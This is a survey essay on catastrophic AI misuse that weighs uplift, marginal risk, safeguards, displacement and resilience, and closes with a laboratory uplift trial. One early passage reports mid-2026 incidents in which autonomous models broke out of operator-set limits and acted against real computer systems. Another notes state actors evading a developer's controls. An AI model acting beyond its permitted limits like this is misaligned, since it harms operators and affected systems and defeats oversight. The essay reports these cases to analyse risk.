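# Catastrophic misuse of AI models and the case for making severe harms harder to carry out

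## What catastrophic misuse means and which harms are at issue

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI model, by a person or group, to cause mass casualties or damage on a national scale. The models at issue are mostly general-purpose programs that learn from very large collections of text and other data and can then answer scientific questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nearly everyone who asks them about viruses or software flaws has an ordinary reason. The concern is that a capable model might help the few who intend harm get further than they could alone. This concern has led several AI companies to restrict what their models will help with, and a few governments to start writing rules.

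### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In *misuse*, the user does, as when a hacker turns an AI system against critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *Mistakes* involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* arise between many people, organisations and systems when no single one is at fault. The paper separates these groups because they need different remedies. Checking who a customer is may stop a terrorist, for instance, but would not prevent an accident like the one on the power grid.

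Some real incidents are hard to classify. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several from July and August 2026 in which advanced models, working with some autonomy, broke out of the limits their operators had set and acted against real computer systems. No human attacker was behind these incidents, so they were not misuse. Whether they were misalignment or mistakes depends partly on what the test instructions said, which the paper lists as an open question. The incidents are still relevant to misuse because someone could deliberately ask for an ability that a model has shown by accident.

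Shah and colleagues limit misuse to acts against the developer's wishes. This definition suits a company planning its own defences, but it leaves out a state that trains a model for its own weapons programme. A definition based on harm has to include that case, even though no company's precautions can affect it.

### Where the line of catastrophe runs

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for catastrophic harm. Shah and colleagues write of incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible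 harm of similar weight. "Mass casualties or damage on a national scale" is looser than these and would include an attack that killed several thousand people or one that left a country without power for weeks.

Most misuse of AI today falls far below any of these thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley summit and more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the fullest account of it. The report describes cloned voices and faked videos that tricked executives into transferring millions, and sexual images that people make of others without their consent. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that somebody had made such images of them. These harms are common, and some wreck lives, but they come as many separate acts, each with a limited number of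 victims. Banks, police and legislators can learn from one wave before the next arrives, whereas an engineered epidemic might leave them no time to learn.

Propaganda and surveillance are harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues counted global democratic collapse and permanent authoritarian rule as catastrophic outcomes, which is not obviously wrong. The better reason to treat these harms separately is the practical one that they build up through many everyday uses, often by the government in power, and a company would struggle to find a single request it should have blocked.

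### The harms in turn

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Unlike the other weapons on the list, a pathogen that passes from person to person keeps doing harm after the attacker has stopped. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts biological weapons first because an engineered pandemic could be both more infectious and more lethal than a natural one. The manual work that biology requires has limited the danger so far. Bengio and colleagues name equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures as remaining barriers. Much of the skill is also tacit, learned in the lab rather than from papers.

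Models have made progress here. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The test did not measure whether such advice leads to success in the lab. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats the lowering of such barriers as the near-term risk and the design of pathogens worse than natural ones as the graver long-term risk. In its assessment, the physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. Some of the specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed would put more weight on these bottlenecks. They accept that AI can already design pathogen genomes but insist that producing and spreading the pathogens remains the hard part.

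Chemical agents can kill many people in one place, but they do not multiply, so the toll depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver. Controls on materials make that difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluations of AI models have concentrated on biology, leaving chemical risks less studied.

**Cyberattacks on critical systems.** An attack on electricity, water, hospitals or payments could do national damage because so much else depends on them. Respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues located the weakest points in small operators of essential services, such as rural power companies and municipal waterworks, rather than in large firms with security teams. Bengio and colleagues found that models up to the end of 2025 lost track of long operations and could not recover from simple errors. The researchers knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without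 human help. The incidents of mid-2026 made these findings much less reassuring. Defenders can also limit the harm by using the same tools to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's questions on cybersecurity, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence, but 57% expected the near-term balance to favour attackers.

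80,000 Hours doubts that a cyberattack alone could threaten humanity's survival. In the worst cases it describes, a cyberattack leads to a different catastrophe, for example by setting off nuclear weapons or giving a group the information it needs for a biological weapon.

**Nuclear and radiological harm.** Private groups lack nuclear weapons chiefly because they can't easily get fissile material, which takes a large industry to produce and which states guard closely. Advice from a model does not replace that material. A radiological device, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is easier to make, but its main effects would probably be contamination and fear rather than deaths. The national security practitioners who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues on nuclear questions mostly feared that an AI system would give a false warning or misread events in a crisis,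 and that hurried leaders would trust it. That would be a mistake in the sense above rather than misuse, and no filter on a chatbot would prevent it. Deliberately deceiving a warning system would be misuse, and a few respondents mentioned an adversary planting false data.

**Weapons not yet invented.** The 80,000 Hours overview points out that physicists first theorised about nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, a comparable weapon could appear with even less notice, leaving institutions less time to build norms around it. The overview suggests that one could come from manufacturing with atomic precision, which remains hypothetical. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from unforeseen human-made risks, though such an estimate can rest on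 little more than judgement. For now, the risk is limited because these weapons do not exist and because the organisations most likely to control AI able to invent them are large companies and governments.

### Who might do it, and what they lack

A *novice*, someone without training in the relevant field, lacks knowledge, practical skill, equipment, and the experience to tell a failed step from a successful one. But novices are numerous, so even a small increase in their abilities enlarges the pool of possible attackers. Skilled individuals and groups know one field well but tend to lack expertise in neighbouring fields, as well as the staff, money and secure premises that a long project needs. State programmes have all of these. A model may save them time, but lack of know-how has held them back less than treaties, fear of retaliation and, with a contagious agent, the risk of infecting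 their own people.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, had the will and the means to attempt catastrophic attacks, but fell short. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had tried biological weapons first. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive by any non-state group yet discovered. But its attacks in 1990 went unnoticed and a release in 1993 injured nobody, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. The sect also tried and failed to develop nuclear weapons, as Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) describe in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's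 Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that money, dedicated staff and strong motivation were not enough, and partly blames the sect's paranoid culture for hindering sound scientific judgement. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the group, stressed that biology requires hands-on laboratory skill, as Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported. These obstacles are only partly reassuring, because Bleek also found that repeated failure did not deter the sect, and a group that keeps trying has much to gain from an AI model that can explain what went wrong.

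There is disagreement over which kind of actor AI helps most. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether it mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly enables beginners, and specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were split over whether small groups or states are the chief threat. Recent evidence from one company, the AI developer Anthropic, points towards states. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that Anthropic ties worrying biological research on its models to state actors who routinely evade its controls.

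### Uplift, marginal risk and dual use

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools they already have, such as the internet. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and a comparable group only the usual tools. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often substitute similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because a trial with real weapons could break national law or weapons treaties.

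*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already allow, and it can be much smaller than the uplift suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 12% with models already in circulation, and 13% with a new one. The new model's uplift is eight percentage points, but its release adds only one. A developer who wants to release it will naturally cite the one-point increase. But a series of developers can each add one point without any of them being accountable for the total.

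Something is *dual use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, so a request for it does not alone reveal the purpose. A Google DeepMind researcher said in Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) that information that helps to make a vaccine can also help to make a weapon. Searching for software flaws is also dual use, because intruders look for the same flaws that owners want to repair.

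A *safeguard* is any measure that makes misuse of a model harder. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor requests, reserve some abilities for users they have checked, or ban accounts. Several of these depend on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on servers that its provider controls, so the provider can watch its use and cut it off. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight models greatly benefit research and users with few resources. They add that no one can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that the developer cannot see how it is used.

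### How experts rank the harms

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how concerned they were about eleven scenarios. According to 80,000 Hours, 73% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. More were that concerned about false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). The question did not separate a scenario's severity from its likelihood, so the higher figures may only reflect that false information was already common. The survey also predates every current model.

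In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds, see one another's anonymous reasoning and may revise their answers. One category combined cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The experts who rated it gave on average a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and a 12% chance if they took "pragmatic" measures. When every participant chose three top concerns, this category led with 26.8%, ahead of the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

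The ranking deserves more trust than the percentages. The panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with the measures in place, which suggests that it tended to estimate high. A loss of $100 billion was also enough to count as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than a million deaths. The category also includes autonomous weapons, which armies may use openly. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

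Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned 111 practitioners, most of them current or former US officials, between April and July 2026. Misuse by adversaries ranked first among threats to national security, and 72% placed it in their top three, though respondents had rival states in mind as well as terrorists. Bettelheim and Owens reported that, in this survey of more than 100 experts, 70% believed AI already meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapons development or will within two to three years. But that figure is based on only the 25 respondents who chose to answer the optional section on chemical and biological weapons.

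Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues find that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, though its frequency is poorly measured. They see strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyber operations, but cannot say whether this has made attacks more frequent or severe. They report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and that it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still constrain people seeking such weapons. They do not rank the harms, but the evidence they report is strongest for fraud and weakest for the weapons that could kill the most people. They also recommend no policy, and instead describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while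 waiting for proof may leave societies exposed.

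## The argument for raising the cost of severe harm

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gave an early answer to when developers and governments should act before harm occurs instead of after it. Anderljung and Hazell, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, considered only misuse that large parts of society would condemn, because people disagree about what is harmful.

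### Three places to intervene

The paper divides the path from a malicious plan to its consequences into three stages, which it calls the Misuse Chain. In the first stage, someone acquires the capabilities needed to cause harm. A developer can intervene here with safeguards on the model, and a government can restrict the computing hardware it requires. Some of these capabilities don't involve AI. A toxin designed on a computer hurts nobody until someone makes and spreads it, so the export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on chemicals and their precursors rather than on information.

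After misuse happens, other measures can limit the damage, such as filtering spam, fixing software flaws and removing faked images. Finally, society can respond by prosecuting the offender, compensating the victim or changing the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to send the state of Idaho 1,001 comments on its Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them that a model had written them. The US government's portal for public comments has since added checks against automated submissions.

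When limiting the damage and responding afterwards are enough, Anderljung and Hazell prefer them to limits on capability. After the fact, investigators know what someone made and how they used it. A developer knows much less because so many requests are dual use, so limits on capability tend to obstruct legitimate work as well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

The paper multiplies two ratios to judge a restriction. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the proportional reduction in misuse divided by the proportional reduction in legitimate use. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this ratio, but its equation is correct.) A product above 1 means the harm prevented exceeds the benefit lost.

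Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in a million is malicious and does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The model's benefits are then ten times its harms. A filter that stops 80% of malicious requests and 1% of ordinary ones prevents eight times as much harm as the benefit it loses (0.1 × 80 / 1 = 8), so it is well worth having. If it stopped 10% of ordinary requests, that ratio would fall to 0.8 and the developer would do better without it.

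In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say that limits on capability are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, measures at the other stages achieve little by themselves, and the restriction can target misuse specifically. Their example of the second condition is nuclear weapons. Defending against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to control who gets them.

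The same test leads to different conclusions for different models. For AI that designs drugs and could also predict toxic compounds, the two researchers recommend hosted access, a filter on the most toxic results, an approval process for people developing countermeasures, and a log of who produced what. They add that checks by companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more. For phishing emails, they expect filters to work badly because a fraudulent message can look just like a marketing one, so they would rather have providers flag and log suspicious patterns of use and investigate the accounts behind them.

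### The premises

Applied to catastrophic misuse, the reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. A few people want to cause mass harm.
2. Most of them are held back by a lack of skill, time or materials.
3. AI models may supply some of what they lack.
4. A safeguard can reduce the expected number of attacks without stopping all of them.
5. Some harms are irreversible, so repairing the damage afterwards is not enough.

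If all five are true, making such attacks harder in advance would have some benefit. Whether anyone should do so also depends on how much it would burden legitimate users, so the argument also needs something like GovAI's two ratios.

Aum Shinrikyo is enough to support the first premise, but such groups are rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a lethal biological attack. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise says that non-state groups have had limited success with biological weapons because the weapons are complex.

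The third premise is the most disputed. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that a rented AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that large language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) asked for a precise account of how a model would contribute to physical harm, and for properly controlled tests under realistic conditions, before anyone drew such conclusions. That demand is still fair, particularly because written guidance may not make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

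How far the fifth premise holds depends on the weapon. Engineers can restart a power grid and a bank can restore its records from a backup, but deaths in a hospital without electricity are irreversible. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading while doctors are still identifying it. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work at the research organisation RAND, reports that biology currently gives the attacker a distinct advantage. Defenders still have better access to tools and knowledge, but cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that lead. The argument for prevention is therefore considerably stronger for pandemics than for most cyberattacks.

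### A worked example

The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. In this example, whose figures are all invented, 1,000 people want to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. Together they produce an average of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 attacks a year. AI then triples each person's chance, which adds 0.2 attacks a year. A safeguard removes 80% of that addition, or 0.16. But some of the people it blocks switch to another model or tool, which is called *displacement*, and half of the removed risk comes back.

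| Situation (invented figures) | Expected attacks a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.10 | 10 years |
| AI triples each person's chance | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| Safeguard removes 80% of the added risk | 0.14 | 7.1 years |
| Half of the removed risk returns through displacement | 0.22 | 4.5 years |

Suppose N people each have a chance p of carrying out an attack, and AI multiplies that chance by k. If a safeguard removes a share s of the added risk, and a share d of the removed risk returns, the expected number of attacks is N × p × [1 + (k − 1) × (1 − s × (1 − d))]. Even the leaky safeguard in the last row prevents 0.08 attacks a year, or nearly one a decade. Whether that outweighs the safeguard's drawbacks depends on how bad an attack would be.

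The formula treats all 1,000 people as identical, although a few skilled ones may account for much of the danger. If ten experts accounted for half of the added risk, a safeguard that stopped everyone except them would block 99% of would-be attackers but remove only 50% of that risk. The formula also keeps the number of willing people fixed, although a successful attack might inspire more people and fear of arrest might deter some. Finally, it counts attacks without regard to their size, so a model that made attacks ten times as deadly but no more frequent would not change the result.

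An attacker must also clear several separate hurdles to succeed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory tasks. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One plausible reason is that laboratory work is only one of the obstacles, and some of the people who might cause an outbreak never needed help with it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is a more serious attempt to connect laboratory success to the risk of an outbreak. It converts capability test results into risk estimates using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

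Real estimates start from a much lower base than the example. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, drew on forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic of this size at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

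If we apply the example's invented percentages to these estimates, a safeguard that removed 80% of the added risk and then lost half of that reduction to displacement would lower the risk from 1.5% to 1.02%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, it would save about 480 lives a year on average. That is worthwhile but small compared with what AI might contribute to medicine, and a clumsy safeguard could easily do more harm than good. The argument is much stronger if epidemics that kill millions make up a substantial part of the risk, but nobody has good data on that.

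### "The information is already public"

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is widely available online. If a model adds nothing to what a search engine already offers, its marginal risk is zero, so k in the formula equals 1 and even a perfect safeguard prevents no attacks.

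*A Call for a Quantitative Report Card for AI Bioterrorism* concedes that the Rajneeshees, a cult in Oregon, carried out a biological attack decades before language models existed, and that a determined terrorist could eventually learn from Google Scholar whatever a model might explain. But capability is better understood as how much time and effort a person needs than as something they simply have or lack. A model that turns months of reading into an afternoon reduces both, even if every fact in its answers was already in print. A person can also show a model a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, which they can't do with a library.

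In a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn against restricting a technology too broadly. They give the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. It would at first have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The example also suggests how a safeguard on a hosted model might do better than a ban on publication, since the provider sees the conversation and can sometimes tell a student from someone who has announced a target.

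The objection holds for facts that a search returns within a minute, because blocking them inconveniences students without protecting anyone. It is much less persuasive for help that would otherwise take weeks of a specialist's time, and in those cases k has to be measured.

### Blocked users go elsewhere

When other models offer much the same help, a model adds little marginal risk, and a safeguard on it mostly sends people to those models. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* says that guardrails are modestly effective on hosted models, but that stopping sophisticated users is impractical because they can turn to open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. It concludes that society has to manage the effects of misuse further downstream.

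How damaging displacement is depends on who the blocked user is. Someone who can set up and modify an open-weight model probably needed less help anyway. A novice who relies on the most capable model and its ease of use loses more by switching. The amount of displacement also depends on what other developers do. If only one company refuses a request, d in the formula may be close to 1, but it falls if every company with a comparable model refuses too. The safeguards together therefore achieve a lot, even though each company's safeguard achieves little on its own.

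Downloadable models keep improving, so a safeguard may help only until an equivalent model becomes available. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. With the invented figures above, a safeguard that works for six months prevents 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 attacks in total. The delay helps more if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing of new models could help by giving defenders time to prepare. A software company can repair many flaws in six months, but that is far too short to build a vaccine factory.

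Displacement can also make misuse harder to detect, which the formula doesn't account for. A provider can notice an alarming series of requests, ban the account and alert the police, but nobody is watching once the same person runs a model on their own computer. A safeguard that drives people away at the first suspicious question may therefore lose information that could have led to an arrest. Anderljung and Hazell touch on this when they recommend measures that make a model's output traceable without reducing its usefulness.

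### The case for resilience

The third objection is that safeguards do some good, but the same effort would do more elsewhere, particularly in building *resilience*, society's ability to detect, withstand and recover from an attack that nobody prevented. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) develops part of this case, starting from the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that tried to control everyone able to build a model of a given capability would have to watch ever smaller organisations, and perhaps one day individual citizens.

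Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask what society can do if the capability spreads anyway. They distinguish avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt; defence, which stops the attempt from causing its first harm; and remedy, which limits the consequences of that harm. If a terrorist group wanted to use AI to attack a city's infrastructure, avoidance would include better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them across borders. Defence would include using AI to find and repair flaws, and remedy would include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. The researchers compare these measures with adaptation to climate change, which reduces the damage from warming without reducing emissions.

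To adapt, society has to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works. The paper defines resilience, a little more broadly than above, as the capacity to keep repeating that cycle. It acknowledges that adaptation can be slow. Decades passed between general understanding of the harm from smoking and effective measures against it. Partly for this reason, the paper presents adaptation as a complement to limits on capability and recommends that companies release powerful models in stages, so that others have time to prepare.

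Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want the main defences against misuse to lie downstream of the model, because the model may lack the context to recognise misuse. An attacker who targets a company's employee by email may look up public profiles, choose a target, write a persuasive message and then use the stolen password. None of these tasks need look malicious in isolation, and only the attacker's own software brings them together. They say that attempting to build a model that nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". Strict refusals obstruct good uses, while attackers get round narrow ones by asking for harmless-looking pieces of the task.

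The two authors don't oppose safeguards on models altogether. They say safeguards reduce harmful and biased output and hinder casual attackers. But they would rely on email filters, browser protection and staff training to counter phishing, and on controls on buying materials and screening of orders to counter biological weapons. They also want defenders to have the best AI available, since a model that refuses to look for software flaws is useless to the people who repair them.

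They most strongly criticise what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think it is unenforceable, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, and dangerous, because a society that has relied on one barrier is badly exposed when a model leaks or a rival catches up. Kapoor and Narayanan add in 2026 that such restrictions burden companies for harms that other people commit, and tend to become stricter as capabilities advance. They don't claim that diffusion will be slow enough to protect anyone, because an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

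The phishing example supports their argument well, and Anderljung and Hazell reach much the same conclusion about it. It is less clear that the reasoning applies to pandemics. Anyone might ask for help with a persuasive email, but the most dangerous questions in virology are relevant to only a small number of specialists, whom a provider could check individually. Email filters also improved through many failures that did little harm, and defenses against pandemics can't be improved that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that supporters of safeguards at the model also argue that some outputs are harmful in themselves, and that the developer may be able to stop them most efficiently. The researchers who describe this position nevertheless find many criticisms of it compelling.

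Moving the defences downstream doesn't remove the problem of context either. Edward You represented the FBI in the group that drew up the 2010 US guidance on synthetic DNA orders. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the group had to address both what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. It produced lists for what was being ordered but did much less about intent.

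The money for filters and the money for resilience don't come from a single fund. An AI company that gave up its filters would not spend the savings on monitoring a city's wastewater for pathogens. The objection has more force when applied to governments' attention, which is limited. A legislature that has regulated a few AI companies may feel that it has dealt with the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restrictions appeal to politicians partly because they need only one decision from the executive, while resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They admit that the US government's record on resilience has been poor. That weakens their case somewhat, since a defence can't protect people if governments keep failing to build it.

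Unlike safeguards on models, many resilience measures would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so resilience is worthwhile even if AI adds little to the danger. Its main disadvantage is speed. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that physical defences against disease cannot grow as quickly as AI's assistance in the laboratory might. Combining resilience with safeguards reduces expected deaths more than either does alone. In the worked example, a safeguard makes attacks 27% less frequent after accounting for displacement. If better preparation also halved the deaths per attack, expected deaths would fall by about 63%.

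### Layered defence and deterrence

Proposals from 2026 mostly combine prevention with resilience. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, describes a RAND report from August that recommends nine measures. Some would restrict information or materials, and others would help detect or deter misuse. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" and called for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". She acknowledged the value of open biological data and proposed tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still use the datasets most open to misuse. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) proposes a similar mix, including removing information from models, enforcing existing equipment controls and improving disease surveillance.

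Layers help because an attacker must get past all of them. If three layers each missed half of all attempts, and did so independently, only one attempt in eight would succeed. But the layers are probably not independent, because a person skilled enough to get past a model's filter is also more likely than average to get past the next check. The real success rate would therefore be higher than one in eight.

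RAND's analysts also distinguish six kinds of attacker, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). These range from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences are close to America's. Denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, though a state has more to lose and is easier to deter. Groups driven by ideology are hard to deter but fairly vulnerable to disruption. The analysis covers only events roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one.

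Deterrence usually works either by punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation, or by denial, which persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. Both are difficult with biological weapons. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) observe that a weapons programme can hide inside legitimate research, that its effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and that responsibility is often hard to establish. They conclude that denial alone is insufficient.

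The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, which Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and J. Michael McQuade published in August 2026, proposes deterring attackers by convincing them that an attack would not succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. The report recommends nationwide wastewater monitoring, a permanent capability to trace an engineered pathogen to its source, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. It combines these measures with limits on AI. Its first group of recommendations concerns prevention and includes mandatory safety tests before high-risk models are released, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

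This kind of deterrence works only if the attacker weighs the chances of success. A government planning a covert attack probably would. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying after repeated failures, and a sect that expects the end of the world may not care how quickly a country can produce vaccines. Against such groups, good preparation would still save lives, but it might not prevent the attack. Safeguards on AI models matter most here, because these groups are also likely to lack expertise that a model could supply.

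Many of the other defences will take time. According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. If publicly available models trail the most capable ones by only a few months, safeguards on hosted models cannot provide protection for the years that measure would take. A government that accepts the argument for these safeguards therefore has reason to start on the slower measures at the same time.

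## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Uplift trials with novices can partly test whether AI models supply what a would-be attacker lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

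### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

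All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory that supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to teach them. They attempted five routine tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence: a warm-up, three core tasks and a follow-up measurement. The virus they used cannot reproduce by itself.

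Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance, with completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they learned which participants were in which group. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

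Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Stage | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |
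| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The one-sided P value for the main outcome was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI raised completion, and very little evidence that it didn't, because the comparison depends on nine people. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

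Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%, roughly one time in four. By the standard formula, a trial would need at least 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

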